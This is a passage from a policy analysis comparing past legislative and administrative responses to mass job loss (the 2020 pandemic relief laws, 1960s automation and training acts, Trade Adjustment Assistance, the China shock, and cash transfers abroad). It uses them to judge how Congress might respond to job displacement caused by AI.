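### Britain and Germany

If parliamentary government were the main reason for speed, Britain and Germany should have acted much faster than the United States.

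| Country | Main measure | Government backs the measure | Law in place | Days | Scheme already running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Easier access to short-time pay | 8 March 2020 | 13 March | 5 | Yes |
| Britain | 80 per cent of wages for staff sent home | 20 March 2020 | 25 March | 5 | No |
| United States | Cash payments and higher unemployment benefits | 17 March 2020 | 27 March | 10 | Partly |

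Under German short-time work rules, an employer cuts hours instead of jobs, and the federal employment agency replaces at least 60 per cent of the lost net pay. Germany had used the scheme heavily in 2009. In March 2020 the governing parties agreed to open it to firms where 10 per cent of the staff had lost work, down from a third. Both chambers approved the enabling law on the same day, and the government issued the new rules by decree on 25 March, backdated to the start of the month. Germany's coalition government and strong second chamber meant there were several veto players, but all of them wanted the change.

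Britain had no comparable scheme. On 20 March the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced that the government would pay 80 per cent of the wages of employees whom firms kept on but had no work for, up to £2,500 a month. The Coronavirus Act, a wider emergency law, provided the powers, and the Treasury did not issue the detailed rules until 15 April. But employers could act on Sunak's announcement at once, because they could trust a government with a majority of about 80 to keep its promise. American employers and states could not rely on Trump's August announcement in the same way.

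Launching a new programme quickly depended more on existing records than on an existing benefit. The British tax authority already received each employee's pay details from employers every payday, so it could open the furlough scheme to claims on 20 April. Sunak announced a scheme for self-employed people on 26 March, but they could not claim until 13 May. People who had recently started a business did not qualify because they had not yet filed the required tax returns.

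The parliamentary advantage was clearer in the autumn. Britain's scheme was due to close on 31 October, and the government extended it that day, when it announced a second lockdown. The decision came late, and redundancies reached a record that autumn, but wage support continued without a break. In the United States, the weekly supplement had lapsed in July, and Congress did not restore one until December. Veto player theory predicts this pattern. Extra veto players added little delay in March, when nearly everyone wanted the same thing, but a great deal once they disagreed. However, three rich countries facing the same emergency are too few to prove the theory, and their experience does not show how a parliament would respond to a slower or less obvious shock.

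### Whether an AI shock would get the same response

American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, makes the simplest case for optimism in its commentary *AI and the Policy Apocalypse*. It does not expect AI to match the shock of April 2020, when 20 million Americans lost their jobs and the unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points in a month. The unemployment system had many problems but survived, so the group argues that it should survive AI too. It adds that food aid, Medicaid and similar programmes help poor families regardless of how they became poor.

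The argument is persuasive about the volume of claims. If AI displaced people over several years, state agencies would probably never face another month like April 2020, when nearly every state's computer system crashed, as Evermore recalls. The argument is weaker as evidence about legislation, because Evermore credits emergency laws with covering the self-employed and with increasing and extending benefits. Without those laws, most self-employed people would have received no unemployment benefits, and the same would be true after an AI shock unless Congress acted again.

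A second argument for optimism is that AI could make relief easier to pay for. The pandemic shrank the economy just as governments needed to spend, whereas a technology that replaced workers would presumably raise output, and with it tax revenue. In the mildest scenario in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), AI raises annual productivity growth in most of the private sector by half a percentage point, and everyone's income grows in proportion. The economy is about 5 per cent larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been, and 16 per cent larger after three decades. Federal revenue is currently about 17.5 per cent of GDP, so after ten years the government would be collecting extra revenue worth roughly 0.9 per cent of GDP a year, whereas the CARES Act alone cost nearly 8 per cent of GDP.

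After 30 years in this scenario, federal debt is lower by 39 per cent of GDP than it would otherwise be. Of that, 30 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from revenue growing faster. Much of the windfall would therefore disappear if Congress spent it on new benefits. A larger boom would bring in more revenue, but a growing share of income might go to owners of capital, and the American Action Forum accepts that tax rates might then need to change. Changing them would require a separate law, and some people would clearly lose from it.

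The availability of money did not determine the timing in 2020. Congress borrowed trillions in March without expecting a windfall, then spent the second half of the year disagreeing while it could still borrow at low interest rates. Federal debt is now about as large as the economy's annual output, so a windfall might matter more next time, but it would not produce a majority by itself.

The circumstances that produced the majority of March 2020 are harder to repeat. One was that nobody disputed that the virus and the measures taken against it were causing the job losses. By contrast, economists still disagree about how much AI explains the weak market for young graduates. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), an essay, predicts that a backlash against AI will begin in earnest only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. Its author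 admits that the figure is arbitrary. If the essay is right that both conditions are needed, job losses alone may not create the pressure Congress felt in 2020.

The pandemic also reached every legislator's constituents at once. McConnell said that more than 175 million Americans were under advice to stay at home when the Senate voted. Exposure to AI is more concentrated. The essay reports that five states account for about half of American use of Anthropic's model Claude but only 38 per cent of the working-age population. If job losses followed that pattern, many pivotal senators would see few in their own states. The losses might spread more widely, though, because it is hard to predict which jobs firms will automate. Voters also respond to what happens to relatives and neighbours, so the political effect could reach well beyond the people who lose work.

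Legislators in March 2020 expected the emergency to end. McConnell called the CARES Act emergency relief rather than stimulus, and Congress limited the $600 supplement to about four months. This made it easier for senators who disliked the policy to vote for it. Britain and Germany also expected jobs to return when they paid firms to keep workers. Such support makes much less sense if software now does the job. People displaced by AI might need years of help or a new occupation, and Congress takes far longer to pass a permanent programme than a temporary one.

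Few people blamed the unemployed or their employers in the spring of 2020. One speech in the Congressional Record (2020) for 22 March describes companies whose business was "crushed by their own government for the sake of public health". Governments had a plain duty to compensate for the closures they had ordered, and they did not want people out looking for work. After an AI shock, some legislators would ask why a laid-off programmer had not retrained or taken one of the jobs still available. Republicans were asking similar questions about the $600 supplement by the summer of 2020, while the virus was still spreading.

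Another difference is that some people would openly gain from an AI shock. A few industries did well out of the pandemic, but in March 2020 almost every business owner was frightened, and the CARES Act offered help to companies as well as households. If AI raised profits while eliminating jobs, the people who profited could pay for relief, but they would also have the means and motive to resist a tax. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the New Deal was possible partly because the financial elite had suffered along with everyone else. Congress would have to settle who pays for relief, a dispute it avoided in 2020 by borrowing.

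The pandemic laws give Congress a model it lacked before. The research group Equitable Growth treats the extension of benefits to people not covered by unemployment insurance as a lesson for AI disruption, and staff could adapt the 2020 text quickly. But fraud in the programme gives opponents an argument they did not have in 2020. *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute opinion piece in the New York Post, attacks plans to copy the programme and calls for reform of the existing safety net, on which the federal government already spends $1.2 trillion a year.

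A sudden, nationwide wave of AI layoffs could still bring a response like the one in March 2020. For slower job losses, the months after May 2020 are probably a better guide. Unemployment stayed at or above 6.7 per cent in those months, higher than the 6 per cent it would reach if it rose two points from its November 2026 level. But unemployment at that level was not enough by itself to make Congress pass a large relief law for more than seven months, even though two House bills were already written. Congress might feel more pressure in an AI shock, because unemployment would be rising, whereas it was falling in those months of 2020.

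## Gradual job losses from trade and automation

Congress has twice faced job losses that built up over years. In the 1950s and 1960s, factories installed automatic machinery, and after 2000 Chinese imports displaced manufacturing workers for most of a decade. Both times, Congress responded much more slowly and on a much smaller scale than it did in March 2020.

### The automation debate of 1955 to 1966

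In October 1955, a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report, led by Representative Wright Patman, held nine days of hearings on automation. According to Time's *AUTOMATION*, the union leader Walter Reuther described an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117, and he warned of mass unemployment. The subcommittee's report, *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), mainly recommended keeping the economy growing so that people who lost their jobs could find others. It also advised policymakers to look three to five years ahead and to help places with persistent unemployment, but it saw no need yet for broad economic legislation because the Employment Act of 1946 was already in force.

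*MDTA*, Kremen's history for the Labor Department, quotes another witness, Walter Buckingham of the Georgia Institute of Technology, on why the losses were hard to see. Buckingham said that firms seldom fired the displaced worker: "He is the one who is not hired." Recent payroll data show much the same pattern among young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, whose state had declining coal towns, had already introduced a bill to help depressed areas. It offered loans to industry, money for public facilities, and retraining with extended unemployment benefits. An early version passed the Senate but died in the House Rules Committee. Congress passed later versions in 1958 and 1960, but President Eisenhower vetoed both because he thought they spent too much and weakened local responsibility. Kennedy criticized the vetoes in his campaign and signed a similar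 bill in May 1961.

That law mainly helped places, so Kennedy also proposed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which would train unemployed people and pay them an allowance for up to 52 weeks. Kremen reports that liberals and conservatives both liked retraining but argued over whether the Labor Department or the state vocational schools should run it. The schools' lobby proposed 34 amendments, and a Senate subcommittee accepted 20 of them. House Republicans feared that the allowance would lead to a federal takeover of unemployment insurance, and the bill was still in the Rules Committee when Congress adjourned in September 1961. In February 1962, the House passed a version close to the Senate's by 354 votes to 62.

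| Measure | Bill sent or introduced | Signed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to depressed areas | July 1955 | May 1961 | 69 |
| Manpower Development and Training Act | May 1961 | March 1962 | 9.5 |
| Expansion of the training programme | February 1965 | April 1965 | 3 |

Congress enacted the training law nine and a half months after Kennedy's bill, but 77 months after Patman's hearings. It expanded the programme much faster than it had created it. A University of Delaware account records that the 1965 expansion passed the House by 395 votes to 0. Adding to an existing programme again met less resistance than creating a new one, although the larger Democratic majorities after the 1964 election also helped.

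In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to study whether technology was causing unemployment. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. It attributed the high unemployment of the previous decade mainly to weak demand, but accepted that technology helped determine which people lost their jobs. It recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work. By then, tax cuts and other measures had helped reduce unemployment from 5.4 per cent to about 4 per cent, and the public was losing interest in automation. Congress never enacted the minimum income, and the closest attempt, Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, failed. Congress funded temporary public jobs in 1971, but in response to a recession.

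*Lessons From 1955* (Frazier, 2025) recommends the subcommittee's approach as a model for AI policy, partly because economic growth helped displaced factory workers find other jobs. The fall in unemployment by 1966 supports this view. But growth helped much less in places that depended on one industry. Coal mining employment fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, and the commission's chairman described Appalachia as evidence of the country's failure to cope.

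### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The government had a more obvious duty to people who lost their jobs because of its own tariff cuts. The president of the steelworkers' union proposed special help for them in the early 1950s, and Kennedy, then a senator, introduced a bill in 1954. It became law eight years later, when Kennedy was president and needed organised labour's support for a new round of tariff cuts. *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* (Hornbeck and Rover, 2011) shows that Congress has usually expanded the programme as part of a bargain over trade.

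The law helped nobody for about seven years. Applicants had to show that a tariff cut was the major cause of a rise in imports, and that the imports were the major cause of their job losses. A "major" cause meant one more important than all the others combined. All 18 petitions failed from 1963 until 1969. This implementation lag was longer than the 53 months Americans waited for their first monthly old-age pensions.

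In 1974 Congress required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to job losses for workers to qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance, and it gave the Labor Department 60 days to decide each case. Claims rose sharply around 1980, when Japanese cars took sales from American manufacturers, and the programme's cost rose too. Congress cut its funding by $2.6 billion in 1981, and the programme remained just as unstable afterwards.

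| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Congress expands the programme in return for giving the president authority to negotiate trade deals |
| 2009 | The Recovery Act adds service workers and more money |
| 2011 | The 2009 additions expire in February; Congress restores many of them in the autumn |
| 2014 | Narrower rules return under an expiry clause |
| 2015 | Congress renews the programme, again with an expiry clause |
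| 2021 | Narrower rules return and exclude new groups of service workers |
| 2022 | The programme closes to new petitions |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023), the process began when a group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency petitioned the Labor Department, which investigated whether foreign competition had contributed to the layoffs. If the department approved the group, each member could apply to the state for training and, after regular unemployment benefits ran out, for weekly payments at the same rate. Unemployment benefits and these payments together could last up to 130 weeks. People aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years.

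These benefits were generous by American standards, but they reached few people. Someone had to know about the programme and file a petition, and the department had to agree that trade had caused the job losses. A shopkeeper whose customers had worked at a closed factory had no claim. The weekly payments also required enrolment in training, which suits someone starting a new career better than someone who needs a wage at once. In the 2021 fiscal year, 51 per cent of participants received training, 11 per cent received the wage supplement, and fewer than 1 per cent received money to look for work elsewhere or to move.

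Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) closed in 2022 because a 2015 law had set an end date and Congress did not renew the programme. The House approved renewals in November 2021 and February 2022 as parts of larger bills, but the Senate's version of one bill and the final version of the other left them out. The Department of Labor estimated that the closure would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year. People already in the programme could finish, and *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), a fact sheet from the United Steelworkers union, counts only 3,110 still receiving help by the end of September 2023.

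### The China shock

China's share of American spending on goods rose from 0.6 per cent in 1991 to 4.6 per cent in 2007. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) measured the effect on jobs by comparing commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. It used each zone's mix of industries to estimate its exposure to Chinese imports. For example, it assigned 1 per cent of the growth in furniture imports to a zone with 1 per cent of the country's furniture workers.

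American imports from China might also have grown because American demand changed. To exclude this effect, the economists predicted the growth of Chinese exports to the United States from the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. They assumed that these exports grew mainly because Chinese industry became more competitive, not because demand changed in all the rich countries at once.

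The table compares a zone more exposed than three-quarters of all zones with one more exposed than only a quarter, between 2000 and 2007.

| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed zone |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing employees | 4.5 per cent lower |
| Share of population in work | 0.8 percentage points lower |
| Average weekly earnings | 0.8 per cent lower |
| Unemployment, disability and income assistance benefits per person | 2 to 3.5 per cent higher |

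Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for very little of the increase in benefits. For each extra dollar it paid per person in exposed areas, Social Security Disability Insurance paid more than $30 extra. In an early draft, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that total government transfers rose by about a hundred times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance did. Even that larger increase replaced only a small part of the income that households had lost. Most people who go onto disability insurance stay on it until they retire or die, so it was an expensive substitute for temporary help.

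*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes 1.5 to 2 million lost manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline, to Chinese competition. It also follows individual workers until 2019. Few moved away or found jobs outside manufacturing. Most stayed in the industry until retirement, and their earnings grew more slowly.

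Congress never passed a major law specifically for these workers, so its response is hard to date, and a strict count would give no lead time. A looser count could start in October 2000, when the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations, which removed the risk of sudden tariff increases. Counting from then, the 2002 expansion of Trade Adjustment Assistance took 22 months and the 2009 expansion took 100. But the 2002 expansion was a concession made to secure new negotiating authority for the president, and the 2009 expansion was part of a recession law and expired after two years.

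Legislators also lacked a credible national estimate of the damage until most of it had happened. Chinese exports to the United States had levelled off by about 2010, but *The China Syndrome* did not appear in the *American Economic Review* until 2013. People in individual towns knew much earlier that their factories were closing.

### Why the pressure on Congress stayed weak

Two million jobs lost over seven years is about 24,000 a month, too few to stand out in national statistics. The unemployment rate averaged 4.0 per cent in 2000 and 4.6 per cent in 2007, so the economy would have looked healthy judging by that rate alone. Local figures could also be misleading, because by 2013 new jobs in shops, restaurants, schools and health care had made up for the lost factory jobs in exposed areas. But most of these jobs went to younger people and immigrants, and many paid less.

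The cause was also open to dispute. Even the best-known estimate attributed three-quarters of the decline in manufacturing jobs to causes other than trade with China, such as automation. AEI, a think tank, published a critique arguing that this trade may have eliminated far fewer manufacturing jobs than people think, or even added some. Workers who lost their jobs could rarely tell which cause was responsible. Legislators who disagree about the cause can also disagree about the remedy, and if people must prove a particular cause to get help, many will get none.

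Although the losses were severe in some towns, those towns were scattered across the country and had different industries. A furniture town in North Carolina and a coal town in Pennsylvania might both need help, but their representatives had no particular reason to support the same bill. Douglas faced this problem in the 1950s. He gained important Southern support by extending his bill to rural areas, but the extension also gave Eisenhower another reason to veto it.

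Existing benefits further reduced the pressure on Congress to act. Disability insurance and health programmes supported some displaced workers without a new vote, so Congress could avoid deciding whether they deserved more. Trade Adjustment Assistance resembled policy drift in that it let politicians say help was available even though few people received it.

Autor and colleagues (2025) report that exposed areas became more likely to elect Republicans from the party's right wing, often in place of moderate Democrats. Voters in exposed regions of Europe moved towards nationalist parties. Economic distress can therefore change who governs without producing a law that replaces lost income.

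### Whether slow change gives people time to adjust

Slow change has advantages that these histories can obscure. Some older workers can retire before their jobs disappear, and others can retrain before too many people need the same courses. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, uses a model to estimate how much speed matters. AI eventually automates 35 per cent of work in the main scenarios, and only the pace differs. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve:

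da/dt = κa(1 − a)

where a is the share of eventual adoption reached so far and κ sets the speed. In the slow case (κ = 0.3), adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, and at the peak 2.6 per cent of the workforce is displaced each year. In the fast case (κ = 1), it takes 4.4 years and the peak is 8.75 per cent.

Displaced people then wait to complete retraining or find another route into work. If U is the number waiting and Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, both as percentages of the workforce, the number who succeed each year is

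Z(1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

A person needs about nine and a half months to get through the system when hardly anyone is waiting. If the system can handle 2.625 per cent of the workforce a year, the expected wait is 15 months when 2 per cent of the workforce is in the queue and 29 months when 6 per cent is. As waits lengthen, more people give up and move to disability benefits or early retirement.

In the slow case, 8 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26 per cent in the fast case. If the system has half the capacity, the shares rise to 24 and 45 per cent. Each person who joins the queue also makes others wait longer. At the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Employers have no reason to consider this cost when deciding when to automate.

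These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Levy Yeyati set the 8 per cent to match a survey of displaced American workers, and nobody has measured the capacity of the whole system. The main federal training programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, while the slow transition would displace about 4.5 million Americans a year at its peak. Most people find new work without a federal course, so the real gap is smaller than this comparison suggests, but it is probably still large.

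The China shock shows the risk of relying on time alone. Affected workers had years to move or retrain, but few did either. Retirements helped factories shrink with fewer layoffs, and a fall in the number of young people entering manufacturing accounts for 56 per cent of the long-term decline in manufacturing employment. But this shifted much of the harm to people who would otherwise have started careers in manufacturing. Time helps more if a government uses it to expand training and support before demand for them grows.

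Suppose the wait for a new law begins when AI reaches 10 per cent of its eventual adoption. The table gives the model's estimates of the share of the remaining job displacement that would happen before signing if the law took as long as the 1962 training act, by each of the two measures.

| Time until the law is signed | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 months, as from Kennedy's bill | 3 per cent | 11 per cent |
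| 77 months, as from the 1955 hearings | 37 per cent | 98 per cent |

If adoption is slow, a law delayed by more than six years could still help most of the affected workers. If adoption is fast, the same delay would make the law almost useless as preparation. A fast transition would probably put more pressure on Congress to act, so the bottom-right figure is a worst case. The slow case is less reassuring than it looks, because legislators would have less reason to act during the extra time.

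### How AI may differ

The 1955 subcommittee expected automation to have little effect on people in the professions, trade, finance and government. Many jobs in those fields now involve tasks that AI can do. Office workers tend to be better paid and better educated than the factory workers affected by earlier shocks, and such people vote and donate to campaigns more often. Many also live near journalists, officials and party donors. If office workers lost their jobs in large numbers, legislators would probably hear about it sooner. Regular unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of a high salary, so these workers would have a strong reason to ask for more.

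Congress might not act sooner if AI displaced well-paid office workers. Other voters might object to extra support for people with savings and degrees. Legislators might also expect well-paid workers to recover without help, as many did after the China shock. By 2019, manufacturing workers who had started in the top third of earners had almost caught up with similar workers in places less exposed to Chinese imports, while those in the bottom third had suffered large employment losses. AI could make such recoveries rarer if it reduced demand for experienced office workers in many industries at once.

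Workers displaced by AI may also lack the bargaining power that produced Trade Adjustment Assistance. Presidents needed votes in Congress for their trade policies, so labour's allies could demand help for workers in return. Companies can adopt AI without such a vote. The closest equivalent to a trade bill may be a federal law to override state AI rules, which Congress has considered and some companies want. Legislators could make support for displaced workers a condition of passing it.

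Trade Adjustment Assistance also offers lessons for designing that support. Dunn, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, proposes that states automatically enrol workers in similar benefits when their employer gives notice of a mass layoff. Workers would not have to petition for help, and if the benefits covered every mass layoff, there would be no need to argue about whether AI was the cause. But the proposal would still miss graduates who can't find a first job, because employers give notice only when they lay people off.

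## From signature to payment

Trade Adjustment Assistance helped nobody for about seven years after it became law. Payments under the 2020 relief laws began within weeks, but the wait varied widely by programme and state. Much of that variation depended on how much an agency already knew about the people it had to pay.

### Payment times in 2020 and 2021

The one-off payments were the easiest to deliver because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, already knew most households' incomes and had bank details for many households. Its official date for the first payments was 15 April 2020, 19 days after President Trump signed the CARES Act, although some people got the money a few days earlier. By early June the IRS had sent about 159 million payments, roughly 120 million of them by direct deposit. People who needed a cheque or a prepaid card generally waited longer. The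 IRS became faster with practice, and the official payment date came eight days after signature in the second round and six days after in the third.

The unemployment programmes depended on the states. Auditors for the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) asked 59 jurisdictions, including territories and Pacific island nations linked to the United States, when they made their first payment under each programme. The table shows the number of days from the signing of the CARES Act to those payments, with medians calculated from the individual answers.

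| Programme | Answers | Average | Median | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 weekly supplement | 52 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 111 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, for the self-employed and others | 52 | 38 | 31 | 3 | 111 |
| 13 extra weeks of benefits | 49 | 50 | 49 | 12 | 101 |

For the first two programmes, the median is a better guide than the average, because three Pacific island jurisdictions took between 89 and 111 days and raised the averages. Some of the dates are doubtful, since the states reported them themselves. New Hampshire reported making its first Pandemic Unemployment Assistance payment after three days, which would be six days before the Labor Department issued instructions. Massachusetts reported paying the extra weeks of benefits after 12 days, but the supplement due on top of them only after 53.

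The date of the first payment is also a poor guide to when most people got their money. The federal standard for regular unemployment benefits is that 87 per cent of claimants should receive their first payment within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state's rules. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's follow-up audit, *COVID-19* (2022), found that only 5 of 53 agencies met this standard in the year from April 2020. Louisiana paid 88 per cent of claimants on time and Florida 39 per cent. Nationwide, at least 6.2 million of 29 million people waited a month or more.

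After the first wave of claims, the share of payments made on time fell from 67 per cent in the second quarter of 2020 to 51 per cent in the third. Part of the fall may reflect agencies working through a backlog, because a difficult claim from April that the state paid in July would count as a late payment in the third quarter.

### Why the supplement came before the new benefit

Anyone who qualified for at least $1 of unemployment benefit in a given week also received the $600 supplement. States had already checked the identity and eligibility of people on regular benefits and had a way to pay them, so they only had to add a fixed sum to each payment. Congress chose a flat amount partly because officials warned that old state computers could not quickly calculate a different supplement for each claimant.

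Pandemic Unemployment Assistance had eligibility rules of its own, which Whittaker and Isaacs (2021), in *Current Status of Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits*, set out. To pay a self-employed person, a state had to:

1. create a new application, because unemployment insurance relies on wage records from employers and the self-employed have none;
2. establish that the applicant could not get regular benefits;
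3. establish that the applicant was out of work for one of the Covid-related reasons in the law, could not work from home and was not on paid leave;
4. set a weekly amount, which could exceed the minimum only if the applicant documented past earnings;
5. ask the applicant to confirm the Covid-related reason again for later weeks.

States had to build software for these steps while the federal rules were still changing. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General studied 12 states most closely, and officials there complained that new guidance reinterpreted points they had thought were settled. One state received about $350,000 to set up the programme but spent more than $4 million. Congress saved some time by letting applicants vouch for their own eligibility, but this made fraud easier.

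The extra weeks of benefits are an exception. Most earlier extensions had opened within three weeks of the president's signature, but the 2020 extension was the slowest of the three measures to start. States had to confirm that each claimant had used up regular benefits and could not start a new claim. The Labor Department issued instructions for the extension on 10 April, five days after those for the self-employed. States may also have given it a low priority, since most people who lost their jobs that spring still had months of regular benefits left.

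All three programmes competed for the same staff and computers. Americans filed more than 57 million initial claims between late March and 1 August 2020, compared with 11 million in all of 2019. The 12 states studied closely averaged 816 people working on unemployment insurance before the CARES Act and nearly 3,000, including contractors, by the end of July. New staff had to learn the rules remotely while claims piled up.

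The auditors also found that states with modernised computer systems started Pandemic Unemployment Assistance 8 days sooner, on average, than states still planning to modernise, and the extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner. Without the US Virgin Islands, which took 101 days to start each programme, the gaps shrink to about 5 and 12 days. States with modernised systems started the supplement no sooner on average. Kentucky was among the quickest to start all three programmes even though it was still planning its new system, while Florida had finished modernising and still paid most regular claimants late.

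### The Civil Works Administration

The Civil Works Administration paid more than 800,000 people within three weeks of its approval in 1933. Most states took longer than that to make their first payment under the new benefit in 2020. The administration's director, Harry Hopkins, avoided the two main sources of delay because he didn't need a new law or 50 separate state programmes. Taylor and O'Sullivan give the dates.

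| Date | Days after approval | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 1933 | 0 | President Roosevelt approves the plan and its first $400 million |
| 8 November | 6 | The government announces the agency |
| 15 November | 13 | More than 1,000 governors, mayors and relief officials hear the details in Washington |
| 20 November | 18 | The first people start work |
| 23 November | 21 | 814,511 people receive a pay cheque |
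| 21 December | 49 | 3,418,431 people receive a pay cheque |
| 11 January 1934 | 70 | The agency employs 4,263,120 people |

Hopkins had arranged the money before he went to Roosevelt. It came from the $3.3 billion that Congress had authorised the Public Works Administration to spend, so the plan still depended on an earlier law.

Existing organisations did much of the practical work. About half the jobs went to people already on relief rolls, and the Veterans Administration, which already issued cheques nationwide, handled the payroll. Hopkins chose projects that needed little planning, and the agency also hired writers, architects and teachers to work in their own fields. Critics questioned the value of some projects and complained of favouritism in hiring. The first $400 million ran out, and Congress added $450 million. The agency effectively closed on 31 March 1934.

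A president could repeat this today only by finding money that Congress had already approved, as Trump briefly did with disaster funds in August 2020.

### Emergency cash transfers in other countries

Cash programmes that governments set up or enlarged during the pandemic reached about 1.36 billion people worldwide. *Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times* (Gentilini 2022), a World Bank study, reports how long 98 of these programmes took from announcement to first payment. Extending a programme to new people took 26 days on average (range 2 to 119), and raising benefits for people already enrolled took 18 days (range 0 to 67). A few very slow programmes may have pulled these averages above the typical wait.

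Smaller groups of programmes can be compared by type and by how governments found the recipients. A social registry is a government list of households and their circumstances, usually kept to decide who should get help.

| Type of programme | Number | Average days to first payment |
|---|---|---|
| Already running before the pandemic | 4 | 18 |
| New | 69 | 31 |
| Used a social registry | 5 | 11 |
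| Used other databases | 24 | 25 |
| Enrolled people afresh | 14 | 36 |

The differences are in the same direction as in the American figures, but two of the groups are very small. The fastest new programme paid after 2 days, while the fastest of the four existing ones took 16 days.

A second study, SPACE's *Drivers of Timely and Large-Scale Cash Responses to COVID-19*, compares 53 low- and middle-income countries to identify factors associated with faster payment. According to Valentina Barca, who led the SPACE advisory team, governments first paid cash an average of 107 days after their country's first reported case. Countries that used existing data and electronic payments tended to pay sooner. The 107 days include the period before a government decided to act, so they are close to a full lead time. If the programmes in both studies were similar, about 80 of those days passed before the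 announcement and about 26 after it. This split is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that even in poorer countries most of the delay came before implementation began.

Digital records also affected how many people a programme reached. The World Bank's *COVID-19 crisis showed future G2P payments should be digital* reports that countries with digital databases and trusted data sharing between agencies reached 51 per cent of their population on average, compared with 16 per cent for countries that could not check remote applicants against such records. Thailand asked applicants for a national ID number and a few personal details, then checked them against several databases. India paid more than 200 million people within a week of its lockdown, according to *The use of cash assistance in the Covid-19 humanitarian response*, but it lacked a single registry that would have helped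 it find groups such as migrant workers.

None of these comparisons can prove that a registry or a digital payment system made payments faster. Countries that have them probably also have more experienced officials and governments that care more about poor households. Programmes that rely on a registry may also have an easier task, because registries cover only about a fifth of the population on average and mostly list people the state already helps.

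Togo and Japan show that good records are neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for fast payment. Togo had no social registry, so it used its voter register. It launched a mobile-phone payment scheme in April 2020, shortly after its first COVID-19 cases, according to *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. Japan decided to pay every resident, but most deposits arrived in late June and early July because local governments had to handle enquiries and check forms. Postal applications moved faster than online ones, which offices had not prepared for.

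Peru is a better comparison, because the government, the crisis and the benefit were the same for everyone. Gentilini notes that households already in the social registry began receiving the payment in May 2020, while those that had to register first waited until August. Unregistered households may have been harder to reach for other reasons too, but the three-month gap is much larger than the average differences between programmes.

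### Fraud, error and people missed

American states paid faster partly by relaxing safeguards. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that 54 per cent of the agencies answering its survey had suspended some safeguards, and 77 per cent had moved staff from looking for wrong payments to processing claims. For three months, the Labor Department also suspended its main method of measuring errors. On 26 May 2020, two months after the CARES Act, the Office of Inspector General (2020) issued an alert about the risk of fraud in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance.

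Auditors estimated from a random sample of 214 cases that California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan paid $30.4 billion of $71.7 billion improperly in the first six months, or 42 per cent. Likely fraudsters received $9.9 billion, or 14 per cent of the total. In the three years before the pandemic, the same states had averaged 15.6 per cent for improper payments and 2.8 per cent for fraud.

The first two columns of figures in this table cover Pandemic Unemployment Assistance alone, and the last two also include the weekly supplement.

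| State | Days to first payment | Claimants paid on time | Improper payments | Likely fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 6 | 75% | 20.1% | 2.2% |
| Michigan | 26 | 84% | 67.9% | 3.9% |
| Georgia | 28 | 83% | 38.4% | 7.8% |
| California | 32 | 88% | 36.6% | 19.2% |

Under federal rules, improper payments include those that lack the right paperwork, so not every improper payment is a theft. Michigan's figure was high largely because the state did not at first ask applicants to certify that they were able and available to work. It had fixed this by mid-June.

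Of the four states, California paid the largest share of claimants on time and lost the most to fraud, while Kentucky paid the smallest share on time and lost the least. This is consistent with a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but four states are too few to establish one. Kentucky was also the first of the four to pay anyone, so launching a programme early does not ensure that most people are paid promptly.

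The auditors picked these states partly because they looked risky, so the results cannot represent the whole country. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits nationally during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 per cent of the total.

Much of this fraud was simple enough to catch without a long delay. By October 2020, states had paid more than $16 billion on suspicious claims that used the Social Security numbers of dead people or federal prisoners, numbers used to file in several states, or suspicious email accounts. A computer can check for these before payment without asking honest claimants for anything more. Yet 20 of the 50 states that answered the 2021 audit's questions about safeguards had not run all the database checks that federal rules required.

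Asking for documents worked less well, apparently because states had too little time to apply the requirement. In December 2020 Congress required people claiming Pandemic Unemployment Assistance to prove that they had worked. Auditors looked at 40 hand-picked cases from early 2021 and found improper payments in 22. In 18 of those, the state had paid without the required proof.

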